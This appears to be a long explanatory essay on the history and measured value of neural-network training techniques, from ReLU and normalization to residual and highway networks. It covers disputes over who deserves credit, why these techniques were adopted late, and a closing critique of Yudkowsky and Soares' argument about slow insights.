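These factors do multiply to about 31, because each record measures a change on top of all the earlier ones. Entrants could also tune everything to one small model and one target, whereas Patel and Han used general-purpose recipes. Many of the savings were tiny, since 77 improvements of 4.6% each would give a 31-fold gain.

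### Saving compute and making training possible

All these multipliers compare methods that can both reach the target. Some of the most important techniques instead let researchers train networks they could not train before.

Suppose an old and a new method give the same loss for any amount of compute up to 10²⁰ operations, and training with the old method diverges beyond that. An experiment at 10¹⁸ operations would show a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1, and someone might reasonably drop the new method as useless. But the old method could never reach a loss that takes the new one 10²² operations, no matter how much compute it used.

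He initialization and residual connections behaved in much the same way, since they helped only the deeper networks in their original tests. Normalization in transformers is another case, because Zhang and Sennrich's transformer failed to train without it. The gains of 1.09 and 1.87 come from comparing one kind or position of normalization with another, and the gain over having none can't be given as a finite number.

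It is not always clear whether a technique only sped up training or made a result possible. Without batch normalization, Bjorck and colleagues' 110-layer network needed about 15 times as many passes through the training data and still ended up less accurate. The factor of 15 therefore understates how much normalization helped in reaching the higher accuracy. Better starting weights might have narrowed the gap.

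Standard accounts of progress therefore give training techniques too little credit. Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute had contributed more to language models than better algorithms had. According to Gundlach and colleagues, compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the period and algorithmic efficiency by more than four. But developers could use that compute only because normalization, residual connections and stable optimizers kept large networks trainable, so part of the gain these accounts credit to compute depended on those techniques.

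Nobody has worked out how large that part is, and faster chips, software for running many of them together and a lot of money were just as necessary. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they could observe. Patel and Han similarly think that better recipes contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, an effect they could not measure with their small runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules make training more stable, even where they save little compute.

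### Techniques that replace one another

Several techniques solve the same problem, which makes it harder to give each one a value. Suppose a network trains well with either normalization or carefully chosen starting weights, and fails with neither. If it has both, removing either one does no harm, so each would get a value of 1, meaning no improvement, in separate ablations. Separate ablations had the opposite effect in the car example, where they made each part look too important.

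In residual image networks, normalization and careful starting weights provide much of the same benefit. Fixup and SkipInit, which rely on starting weights instead of normalization, nearly matched batch normalization at ordinary batch sizes but not at very large ones, where batch normalization still added something.

Warmup and the position of the normalization layer are partly interchangeable, since a transformer that normalizes before each residual branch can train without warmup. Batch normalization made up for most of the disadvantage of sigmoids in Inception. Small batches similarly make up for much of the disadvantage of SGD in language models, but Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128.

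No single technique was indispensable in every case, but a deep network needed some technique to do each job. Some substitutes also need more tuning than others. Batch normalization and Adam work over a wide range of hyperparameter settings. If another method needs many trial runs to match them, those runs add to its total compute, but estimates of compute-equivalent gains usually leave them out.

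The figures below hold only for the networks and targets in the experiments behind them:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Based on results from | Failure without it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU instead of tanh | About 6 on small photographs, probably at least 1.8 in speech | Krizhevsky and colleagues; Maas and colleagues | None in shallow networks | Batch normalization, in part |
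| Factor of 2 in starting weights | About 1 at 14 layers | He and colleagues | A 30-layer ReLU network stalls | Batch normalization |
| Batch normalization | 2.3 by itself in Inception | Ioffe and Szegedy | Inception with sigmoids stays at chance | Fixup or SkipInit, at ordinary batch sizes |
| Layer normalization | About 1.7 in a recurrent model | Ba and colleagues; Zhang and Sennrich | A transformer does not train | Dynamic Tanh |
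| Residual connections | Not measured | He and colleagues | A plain 110-layer network has over 60% error | Orthogonal starting weights with tanh, at lower accuracy |
| Adam or AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 in a small transformer | Gundlach and colleagues; Srećković and colleagues | SGD falls far behind with large batches | SGD with small batches |
| Warmup | Not measured | Xiong and colleagues | The original transformer translates very badly | Normalization before the branch |
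| Learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05 between common shapes, at least 2.5 for decay to zero in a long run | Gundlach and colleagues; Bergsma and colleagues | None | Averaging the weights, in part |
| Normalization before the branch | 1.87 | Gundlach and colleagues | Training often fails without warmup | Warmup |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.44 | Gundlach and colleagues | None | Other position encodings |
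| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 | Gundlach and colleagues | None | Squared ReLU |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 | Gundlach and colleagues | None | Layer normalization |
| Muon instead of AdamW | 1.4 in small models, 1.1 in larger ones | Wen and colleagues | None | AdamW |

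## Earlier versions of these techniques and disputes over credit

A technique can arrive late because nobody has thought of it, or because few people use it after someone has. Rectified linear units spread around 2010, but the formula appeared in a 1941 paper. Residual connections also had earlier versions, but these resemble the later one less closely, and researchers still argue about who deserves the credit.

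Four questions help to judge how far an earlier version anticipated a later one:

- Is the formula the same?
- Did its inventor use it for the same purpose?
- Did anyone show at the time that it helped?
- Did it influence the people who later spread the technique?

A paper with the right formula but no evidence that it helps training gives readers little reason to adopt it.

### The rectifier before 2010

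Alston Householder's 1941 model of nerve fibres used the same formula as the ReLU. But he did not train a network, so his work provides no evidence about training.

Kunihiko Fukushima came closer in 1969 with a vision network that used rectifying units, which he called analog threshold elements. Ten years later he published the neocognitron, an early deep convolutional network. He proposed several ways to train it, with and without labelled examples, but did not use backpropagation. The ReLU's slope of 1 helps only when the training method multiplies slopes together, as backpropagation does, so the slope gave Fukushima no reason to prefer the ReLU to the sigmoid.

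Researchers kept using the function. Christoph von der Malsburg used it in a 1973 model of the visual cortex, and in 2000 Richard Hahnloser and colleagues argued that it makes recurrent networks more stable. But Jarrett and colleagues, and then Nair and Hinton, revived it around 2009 with arguments that did not build on Fukushima's.

Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, complains that AlexNet used Fukushima's 1969 rectifier without citing him. The AlexNet paper credits Nair and Hinton instead. The missing citation does not show that AlexNet's developers knew of Fukushima's work. Schmidhuber also says the rectifier helped but was not necessary. DanNet, a convolutional network from his own laboratory, won four image-recognition contests in 2011 and 2012 without it, thanks to very fast code for graphics chips.

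### Centring and whitening in the 1990s

In the 1990s Yann LeCun and colleagues explained why gradient descent works better when a network's inputs average zero. For a unit with two inputs, no activation function and a loss of half the squared error, the average products of the inputs determine the curvature of the loss. If the inputs are independent, each with mean 3 and variance 1, these averages form a matrix with rows (10, 9) and (9, 10). The curvature is then 19 when both weights increase equally, and 1 when one increases as much as the other decreases.

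The learning rate must stay below 2/19, or the error in the steeper direction diverges. At a rate of 1/19, the error in the flatter direction takes about 13 steps to halve. Subtracting the mean from each input changes the matrix to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a learning rate of 1 then removes both errors in one step.

Whitening also rescales the inputs and removes the correlations between them. Two centred inputs, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them give curvatures of 1.9 and 0.1. Whitening makes both curvatures equal to 1.

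*Efficient BackProp*, the 1998 training guide, recommended these steps for the data entering a network. That year Nicol Schraudolph extended centring to the activations inside the network and the error signals passing back through it, and reported faster learning. Kaiming He and colleagues mention Schraudolph's work as an early use of shortcut connections. A 2012 method by Tapani Raiko, Harri Valpola and LeCun combines centring with shortcut connections. It adjusts each hidden unit so that its output and its slope both average zero, and uses shortcuts to carry the linear part of the signal that this removes.

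Batch normalization had much the same purpose, and its inventors presented it as a way to extend the benefits of whitened inputs to every layer. But its method of normalizing over each mini-batch and backpropagating through the mean and variance was new. The principle was well known by 1998, but a version that worked reliably inside deep networks wasn't invented until 2015, which explains part of the delay.

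### Shortcuts and the LSTM's constant error path

In 1988, Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a small network to tell two interlocking spirals apart. Each layer connected to every later layer, so errors at the output could reach an early layer without passing through the layers between. According to the encyclopedia article *Residual neural network*, they called these links "short-cut connections" and gave them random starting weights. The article also mentions an early neural language model with similar links.

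These shortcuts multiply the input by a matrix of learned weights P, giving Px + F(x), whereas a residual connection adds the input unchanged, giving x + F(x). A signal that passes through many of the learned shortcuts in a row can still grow or shrink. Connecting every pair of layers in a 100-layer network would also require 4,950 weight matrices, instead of the 99 needed to connect only adjacent layers.

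There is no sign that Lang and Witbrock influenced the designs of 2015. Neither the highway network papers nor the original ResNet paper cites them, although the ResNet paper mentions an older practice of connecting a network's input directly to its output.

The LSTM of Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber (1997) is a much closer match. Its memory cell follows the rule

new memory = old memory + input gate × new content

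The input gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that controls how much new content enters. The old memory has a fixed weight of 1, so an error passing back along this path stays the same size over any number of time steps. Hochreiter's 1991 memory units already worked this way.

If each time step counts as a layer, this is a residual connection with a gate in its branch. It served the same purpose, and the LSTM learned tasks with much longer delays than earlier recurrent networks could. However, the LSTM carried signals through time, with the same weights at every step. Another 18 years passed before researchers used the idea to train very deep feedforward networks.

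### Highway networks

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, made that transfer in May 2015. Each layer of a highway network computes

y = T(x) × H(x) + C(x) × x

Here H is an ordinary layer. The transform gate T sets how much of H's output to use, and the carry gate C sets how much of the input to keep. Srivastava and his co-authors set C = 1 − T in all their reported experiments. If x is 2, H(x) is 5 and T is 0.1, the output is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3.

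The transform gate is a sigmoid, T(x) = σ(Wx + b), with its own weights W and constant b. A negative starting value for b makes each layer begin by mostly copying its input. The effect on a deep network is large (this calculation ignores Wx):

| Starting value of b | T | Share of the input carried through 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.2% |
| −4 | 0.018 | 40% |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 88% |

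Srivastava and colleagues name the LSTM as their inspiration, and they took the negative starting value from a 1999 paper on LSTM gates. Their pilot experiments used a more complex block that closely resembled an LSTM unfolded in time.

In July, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) followed with a fuller paper, *Training Very Deep Networks*. It compared highway and plain networks of 10 to 100 layers on MNIST, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each type. Plain networks got much worse with depth, even with scaled starting weights. At 100 layers, the highway network's training loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

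They also tested whether the trained networks used their depth by forcing one layer at a time to copy its input. In a 50-layer network trained on MNIST, about 60% of the layers made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset made up of photographs, removing any of the first 40 or so layers noticeably reduced performance.

### Is a ResNet a highway network with open gates?

The ResNet paper appeared in December 2015, seven months after the first report on highway networks. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) writes that it had become the most cited scientific article of the century by 2025. He maintains that a ResNet is simply a highway network whose gates are always open. Setting both T and C to 1 in the highway formula does give H(x) + x, the residual formula.

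This is correct for the general formula, but not for the highway networks that Srivastava and colleagues tested. These set C = 1 − T, so the gates cannot both be 1. Raising T to 1 lowers C to 0, which leaves a plain layer. Setting both to 0.5 weights the two paths equally but halves the signal on every shortcut. When He and colleagues fixed both at 0.5 in a 110-layer network, the error on CIFAR-10 was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the residual version.

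In the original ResNet paper, He and colleagues call highway networks "concurrent" work and stress the differences. Highway gates depend on the data and have their own weights, which residual shortcuts lack. When the gate on a highway shortcut closes, the layer no longer learns a correction to its input, whereas a residual shortcut always passes its whole input through. He and colleagues add that highway networks had not shown accuracy gains from extreme depth, such as more than 100 layers.

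The highway papers support that last point. Their results at 100 layers are training losses, and the deepest network with a reported test accuracy has 32 layers. On CIFAR-10, Srivastava and colleagues report 91.2% accuracy with 32 layers and 92.5% with 19, although the deeper network had only about half as many weights. The error of residual networks fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to an average of 6.61% at 110. But the residual networks also used batch normalization, which the highway papers do not describe using, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the gates.

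The later test of highway-style gates by He and colleagues comes closer, because it used the same 110-layer network. The error depended heavily on the gates' starting constant. The best value, −6, gave an error of 8.70%, while −7 gave 9.81% and values from 0 to −5 left it above 20%. Gating only the shortcut, again at −6, gave 6.91%, close to the result without gates, probably because such a gate hardly changes the signal. The experiment may still understate what highway networks can do, since the team tuned only the starting constant and otherwise kept the residual network's settings.

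Schmidhuber replies that highway networks perform roughly as well as ResNets on ImageNet, and that gates work better on certain algorithmic tasks. For the ImageNet claim, he cites *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* by Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016). They argue that successive layers in both designs gradually refine an estimate of the same features instead of computing new ones. They describe their experiments comparing the two designs as preliminary.

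It is unclear whether the work was really concurrent. By December, He and colleagues knew the highway papers well enough to cite the first as evidence that plain networks get worse with depth. Their paper does not establish when they began their experiments or where the idea came from. They mention other precedents for learning corrections, such as multigrid methods, which solve equations by computing corrections between coarse and fine grids. Independent invention is plausible, since a third design inspired by the LSTM, Grid LSTM, also appeared in 2015.

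The documents support Schmidhuber's claim that highway networks came before ResNets. The general formula for highway networks also includes the residual connection as a special case. But calling a ResNet a highway network with open gates leaves out its developers' discovery that a simpler network without gates could use more than 100 layers to improve accuracy.

### Schmidhuber's wider complaint and the replies

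The ResNet dispute is part of Schmidhuber's longer campaign over credit. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, Schmidhuber (2013) describes himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment". He has since published critiques of the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, which went to Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

Some of Schmidhuber's claims are on behalf of other people, including Fukushima. He also credits Stephen Hanson's 1990 work as the origin of dropout and Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis as the first publication of modern backpropagation. Counting from 1970 instead of 1986 would add 16 years to the delays in this history, although few neural network researchers knew the method before 1986.

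He also argues that the most cited neural networks all build on work from his own laboratories. His examples include AlexNet, which he considers similar to DanNet, and generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other. He says that transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention are equivalent to a design he published in 1991. As with highway networks, the equivalence applies to a particular version; the standard transformer uses softmax attention.

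Hinton conceded Schmidhuber's point about priority in an online reply in 2020, saying he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He acknowledged that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history. He claimed credit for showing clearly that backpropagation could learn useful internal representations, which made it popular. LeCun was blunter, telling the *New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber kept claiming credit he did not deserve, but his remark did not address any particular claim.

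### From first statement to wide use

The table lists the earlier versions discussed here and two from previous sections, LeCun's scaled starting weights and Rprop's separate step sizes. Only the ReLU kept exactly the same formula, so its gap measures late adoption most directly. The other gaps also include the time researchers spent adapting the early ideas to work in deep networks.

| Earlier version | Year | Technique that spread | Year | Years between |
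|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder's rectifier | 1941 | ReLU | 2010 | 69 |
| Fukushima's rectifier | 1969 | ReLU | 2010 | 41 |
| Lang and Witbrock's shortcuts | 1988 | Residual connections | 2015 | 27 |
| LeCun's starting weights scaled by fan-in | 1989 | Xavier initialization | 2010 | 21 |
| Rprop's separate step sizes | 1993 | Adam | 2014 | 21 |
| LSTM's constant error path | 1997 | Residual connections | 2015 | 18 |
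| Schraudolph's centring inside the network | 1998 | Batch normalization | 2015 | 17 |
| Highway networks | May 2015 | Residual connections | December 2015 | Less than 1 |

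## Why the techniques came so late

By 1998, researchers had published initial weights scaled by fan-in, separate step sizes for each weight, and the LSTM's constant error path. But most people in machine learning had little use for these ideas because they were leaving neural networks for methods that had no stack of layers to train.

### The turn to support vector machines

The best known of these methods was the support vector machine (SVM), a kernel method. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The sign of the score w · x + b decides the class of an example x. Training looks for the shortest weight vector w that scores every example of one class at least 1 and every example of the other at most −1. The gap is then 2 divided by the length of w. If the examples are points on a line and the closest points of the two classes lie at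 1 and 3, then w = 1 and b = −2, which puts the boundary at 2. Only the closest examples, called support vectors, affect the result.

A straight boundary often isn't enough, so an SVM can also use products of its inputs. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 307,720 products of two pixels, which would be slow to compute for every image. The kernel trick avoids this. With two inputs per example,

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

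so squaring a single dot product compares all the products of two examples at once.

In *Data Mining History*, Guyon (2016) dates the invention to 1991, when her colleague Bernhard Boser implemented an algorithm by Vladimir Vapnik. She worked at Bell Labs in the same group as Vapnik, LeCun and Bengio, so researchers on the two approaches were colleagues. LeCun and Vapnik also co-wrote *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which compared methods for reading digits.

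Training an SVM is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global one. Two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings get the same classifier, and neither has to choose starting weights. Training a neural network can give a different result on every run, and if the result is bad, the cause might be the starting weights, the learning rate, the design or bad luck. The online course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, list the usual reasons for switching to SVMs: they worked better, needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a more impressive theory.

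SVM training is convex, so it is guaranteed to find the best boundary for a given kernel, but the kernel may not suit the data. Hinton objected that an SVM learns just one layer of weights, on top of features fixed in advance.

On handwritten digits, the best versions of both methods were almost equal by 1998. These are error rates on MNIST, with an uncertainty of about 0.1 points:

| Method | Error |
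|---|---|
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers | 3.05% |
| Standard SVM | 1.4% |
| Best modified SVM | 0.8% |
| LeNet-5, LeCun's seven-layer convolutional network | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 with distorted copies of the training images | 0.8% |
| Three smaller convolutional networks combined, with distorted images | 0.7% |

The standard SVM used no knowledge of images and would have done just as well with the pixels scrambled. Someone without LeCun's experience of convolutional networks would have compared the SVM's 1.4% error rate with an ordinary network's 3.05% and chosen the SVM. LeNet-5 was much faster to use, needing about 400,000 multiplications per digit against 14 million for an SVM, but it took two to three days to train.

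In 1995 Larry Jackel, who headed the Bell Labs group, bet Vapnik that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large neural networks worked well. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using them. Both were wrong, as Hinton says in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from the same course.

### Layer-wise pre-training

Deep networks came back into fashion in 2006 with layer-wise pre-training, which Glorot and colleagues call a breakthrough. Hinton describes the procedure in *How to do backpropagation in a brain*:

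1. Train one layer of features, without labels, to reconstruct the pixels of each image.
2. Treat the activations of these features as if they were pixels, and train a second layer to reconstruct them.
3. Repeat for as many layers as needed.

Ordinary backpropagation with labels then adjusts the whole network.

In Hinton's version, each layer is a restricted Boltzmann machine, whose units are either on or off. The weight between a pixel and a feature changes by

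ε × (share of real images in which both are on − share of reconstructions in which both are on)

where ε is the learning rate. If the shares are 30% and 20%, the weight rises by 0.1ε. No error signal has to travel through more than one layer at this stage, so the gradient cannot vanish with depth.

In 2009 a pre-trained network misidentified 23.0% of the speech sounds in a standard speech recognition test. The previous best system, which needed to average several models, misidentified 24.4%.

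Hinton at first presented pre-training as a solution to two problems. In the abstract of his talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed the decline of deep networks on scarce labels and the difficulty of finding good weights. By 2015 he had dropped the claim about weights, writing in his slides for *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* that pre-training is not necessary for optimization, though it helps a lot when labelled data are scarce.

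Pre-training may have delayed the simpler techniques by a few years, because it seemed to make them unnecessary. But it also led researchers to them. Nair and Hinton arrived at the ReLU while improving Boltzmann machines, and Glorot and Bengio studied starting weights to learn why ordinary training failed where pre-training succeeded.

### Plain backpropagation on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether large networks needed anything new. They trained fully connected tanh networks on MNIST using backpropagation without pre-training or momentum, and lowered the learning rate slightly after each pass. Before every pass, they made new rotated, stretched and bent versions of all 60,000 training images, so the network rarely saw the same image twice.

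| Hidden layers | Weights | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 23 hours | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 44 hours | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 67 hours | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 115 hours | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 108 hours | 0.44% |

The best earlier results were 0.39% with pre-training and 0.40% without, both from convolutional networks. On 10,000 test images, the gap between 0.35% and 0.39% is four mistakes, which could easily be chance. More importantly, plain backpropagation trained networks with five and nine hidden layers, which many researchers had thought impractical. The benefit of depth is less clear, because the networks with three to five hidden layers also had more weights than the one with two.

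A graphics chip (GPU) made the experiment possible by running the training about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. On an ordinary processor, the best network would have taken about six months to train. Processors of the 1990s were at least 20 times slower than that, so the same training would have taken about ten years.

The distorted images mattered too. The programming project *mnist-deep-mlp*, by cybertronai, repeated the experiment with a much smaller network that trains on a laptop in 80 seconds. The network had an error of 1.17% when trained with distorted images and 2.0% to 2.2% when trained without them.

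Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Their starting weights also happened to suit wide layers. They drew every weight uniformly from between −0.05 and 0.05, whatever the fan-in, which gives a standard deviation of 0.029, close to the 0.032 that the fan-in rule gives for a unit with 1,000 inputs. With their version of tanh, each layer of the nine-layer network multiplied a small signal by about 1.04. In a network with only 100 units per layer, the same weights would have multiplied it by 0.33, leaving about 0.005% of the signal after nine layers. Faster computers therefore also helped by allowing layers wide enough for a fixed range of starting weights to work.

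In a 2011 follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reached a 0.31% error rate by combining several such networks.

### Computers, data and software

Hinton's 2015 slides also list what was "actually wrong" with backpropagation in 1986:

- Labelled data sets were thousands of times too small.
- Computers were millions of times too slow.
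- Researchers chose the starting weights badly.
- They used the wrong nonlinearity.

In his earlier course, the first two factors were hundreds and thousands, and the nonlinearity was not on the list. The numbers are therefore impressions rather than measurements, but they are reasonable. ImageNet's 1.2 million competition images are 165 times as many as the 7,291 digits used for LeCun's 1989 network, and the full collection of 14 million is about 1,900 times as many. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that computing power per euro grows by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, which implies a factor of 60,000 to 16 million from 1986 to 2010.

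Karpathy puts even more weight on resources, arguing in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that computing infrastructure and software have limited progress for decades. He writes that in 1989 LeCun would have recognised nearly everything in AlexNet, so much of the credit belongs to the engineers who made chips faster, hard drives bigger and GPUs programmable. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* supports this by comparing LeCun's 1998 network, which had 60,000 trainable weights, with AlexNet, which had 60 million.

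The techniques could not have made up such a large shortfall in computing power. The biggest saving Ioffe and Szegedy reported, a factor of 14, equals four to six years of hardware progress at the rate Cireşan and colleagues give. Someone who had known about batch normalization in 1990 would still have had to wait many years to train a network like AlexNet.

Large sets of labelled images also depended on new tools. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, first planned to hire students to label the pictures, but calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to two years.

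Software limited who could use the hardware. Cireşan and colleagues explain that until 2007, programmers could run a neural network on a GPU only by rewriting the calculation as graphics operations. Nvidia's CUDA platform then let them use a language similar to C. In the 1990s, LeCun's team had built software in which each part of a network supplied its own backward pass, as in today's libraries, but it ran on the team's own dialect of Lisp. Such software would have been most useful for batch normalization, whose gradient is easy to get wrong by hand.

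### Depth was affordable before it was useful

Lack of computing power does not explain why nobody discovered the techniques in small experiments. LeNet-1, a convolutional network suited to the computers of 1989, needed about 100,000 multiplications per image. A fully connected network with 30 layers of 50 units needs about 86,000 for an image of 16 × 16 pixels. A researcher in 1989 could therefore have trained a 30-layer network, seen it fail and looked for a remedy.

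But researchers had little reason to train a narrow 30-layer network, since it would probably not have recognized digits any better than a convolutional network with a few layers. Depth helps when a network also has many units and a lot of data, and that combination was not yet feasible. Most of the techniques made little difference in the shallow networks that people did use, as Karpathy's updated version of the 1989 network shows.

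Deep networks were rare partly because they did not train, so researchers seldom saw the failure that would have shown them the need for better techniques. This explains the delay better than a simple lack of need does. In recurrent networks, by contrast, long sequences exposed the vanishing gradient early, and the LSTM followed six years after Hochreiter's diagnosis.

Comparing methods was also slow. Training LeNet-5 took about two and a half days, so testing two activation functions with ten learning rates each would have taken about 50 days on the same machine. Confirming a small improvement would have required repeated runs.

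### Beliefs and the number of researchers

Some choices that now look like mistakes had good arguments behind them. LeCun's team used a scaled tanh partly because its outputs are balanced around zero, which speeds up learning. The ReLU's outputs are not, and Glorot and colleagues still had doubts about its hard zeros in 2011. The experiments that resolved these doubts were small, so the doubts probably delayed the ReLU more than a lack of computing power did.

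Two broader beliefs also discouraged researchers from using large networks: that gradient descent would get stuck in a poor local minimum, and that a network with many more weights than examples must overfit. In 1998, LeCun and his co-authors found it "somewhat of a mystery" that their larger fully connected networks did not do worse. Neither belief was foolish, and SVMs seemed to avoid both problems.

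Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who shared the doubts, described in Communications of the ACM a joke among researchers that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He wrote that the few remaining believers put much of their effort into learning without labels, which brought little success on the tests other researchers cared about.

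Vision researchers expected hand-designed features to outperform neural networks, and regarded MNIST and CIFAR as toy problems. Malik told Hinton that only results on real-world images would convince them, so a record on MNIST, such as the one by Cireşan and colleagues, was not enough. SVMs won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, but in 2012 AlexNet won with an error of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the next best team. Even then, Malik recalls, people asked whether the result was fragile and whether gradient descent could be trusted to find good minima. Other groups settled these doubts within a year or two by reproducing and extending the result.

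The shortage of researchers probably slowed everything down, but it cannot explain why some techniques came before others. The field was still small when the ReLU and scaled starting weights spread, and was already growing fast when batch normalization appeared.

### Scoring the explanations

The table gives rough scores for how well each explanation fits each technique. A score of 2 means strong evidence, 1 means some, and 0 means little or none.

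| Technique | Networks too shallow | Too little compute | Too little data | Beliefs | Few researchers | Poor software | Needed another advance first | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Helped two-layer networks on speech and toys, but not the small 1989 digit network |
| Scaled starting weights | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The factor of 2 changed little at 14 layers and was essential at 30; sigmoids limited the benefit |
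| Adam | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Rprop worked on whole data sets but not on the mini-batches that large ones require |
| Batch normalization | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Cannot work on one example at a time, which is how Cireşan and colleagues still trained |
| Residual connections | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No real gain in accuracy at 18 layers, a clear one at 34 |
| Layer normalization | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Followed batch normalization by a year |
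| Cosine schedule | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Gained under 5% over other common schedules, so the benefit takes many runs to detect |
| Warmup | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Solved problems that came with large batches on many GPUs, and later with transformers |

No single explanation fits all eight techniques. The best explanation for the delay of scaled starting weights and residual connections is that networks were shallow, and both techniques matter more with depth. Most of the later techniques solve problems that arose only after an earlier advance. The ReLU stands out because it didn't depend on any other technique, required no extra computation and already had a published formula.

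Cireşan and colleagues' results also weaken the last explanation on Hinton's list, the wrong nonlinearity. Their networks had up to nine hidden layers and used tanh, so the nonlinearity was not what held back digit recognition. The wrong choice did more harm in speech and object recognition, where the ReLU reduced errors even in networks of two to four layers.

### Counting from 1986 and from 2007

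The delay looks much shorter when counted from the time deep networks became affordable. CUDA's first release in 2007 is a reasonable starting point:

| Technique | Years after 1986 | Years after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 24 | 3 |
| Scaled starting weights | 24 | 3 |
| Adam | 28 | 7 |
| Batch normalization | 29 | 8 |
| Residual connections | 29 | 8 |
| Layer normalization | 30 | 9 |
| Cosine schedule | 30 | 9 |
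| Warmup | 31 | 10 |

The average falls from 28 years to 7. The choice of 2007 is debatable. According to an article on Serious Science, researchers had trained feedforward networks of up to seven layers on high-dimensional data by 2003, and counting from then would add four years to each figure. Even 2007 is too early for the latest techniques, since image networks with 20 or more layers became common only around 2014, and He and colleagues published both their starting weights and residual connections in 2015.

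### Yudkowsky and Soares on obvious insights

In *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that researchers often miss a simple solution for decades, even after it becomes important. Their examples are dividing the random starting weights by a constant, replacing the sigmoid with the ReLU, and taking larger steps when tiny gradients keep pointing the same way. They see this as a reason not to count on finding in time the insights needed to make superintelligent AI safe.

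Some of their dates are wrong. They write that scaled starting weights came six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943, or about 2003, but LeCun's team scaled its weights by fan-in in 1989, only three years after backpropagation became widely known. They also write that, to their knowledge, Hinton first proposed the idea about step sizes in 2012. Rprop used the same idea in 1993, although, unlike Hinton's RMSProp, it does not work with mini-batches.

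Their claim that nobody in the twentieth century could make gradient descent work in a network with several layers is also too strong. LeNet-5 had seven layers, and LeCun's networks at one point read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book that Understanding AI quotes. Wrong dates are common in this field. *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (Agarap, 2018) now includes a correction for recent authors who credit it with inventing the ReLU.

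The essay's argument holds for when researchers adopted the techniques, though not for when they first found them. Early forms of all three ideas existed by 1993, but they took about two more decades to spread. The delay matters because a technique does little for people who need a working system until it is in use.

There is weaker support for the claim that simple techniques arrived late even when they were needed. The ReLU is the best example, since it would have helped some of the networks people were already training. In other cases, researchers found solutions fairly quickly once they ran into the problem. The LSTM took six years, and residual connections came within about a year or two of networks deep enough to need them.

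This correction does not entirely undermine Yudkowsky and Soares' conclusion. The quick solutions came from people who could train a network, see it fail and try again many times, losing little each time. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that the first serious failure with superintelligence could be fatal, which would rule out learning this way.

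## What the history suggests about improvements still to be found

The history supports two opposite predictions. Ideas as simple as the ReLU went unused for decades, so others are probably going unused now. But residual connections came soon after the problem they fixed appeared. If fixes usually come that quickly, researchers have already found most of what helps at their present scale and will find little more until they build larger models.

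If many simple ideas remain, a determined search on a network of fixed size should find new techniques with large gains, but if fixes come quickly, it should find mostly better settings and small corrections.

### Byrnes and the ceiling on efficiency

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that little improvement is left to find. He separates changes to the core learning method, such as the network's design and optimizer, from better data, code written for particular hardware, and methods for handling long texts. He guesses that core changes, excluding the transformer itself and good settings for it, made training perhaps 10 times as efficient between 2018 and early 2026, a gain of about 30% a year.

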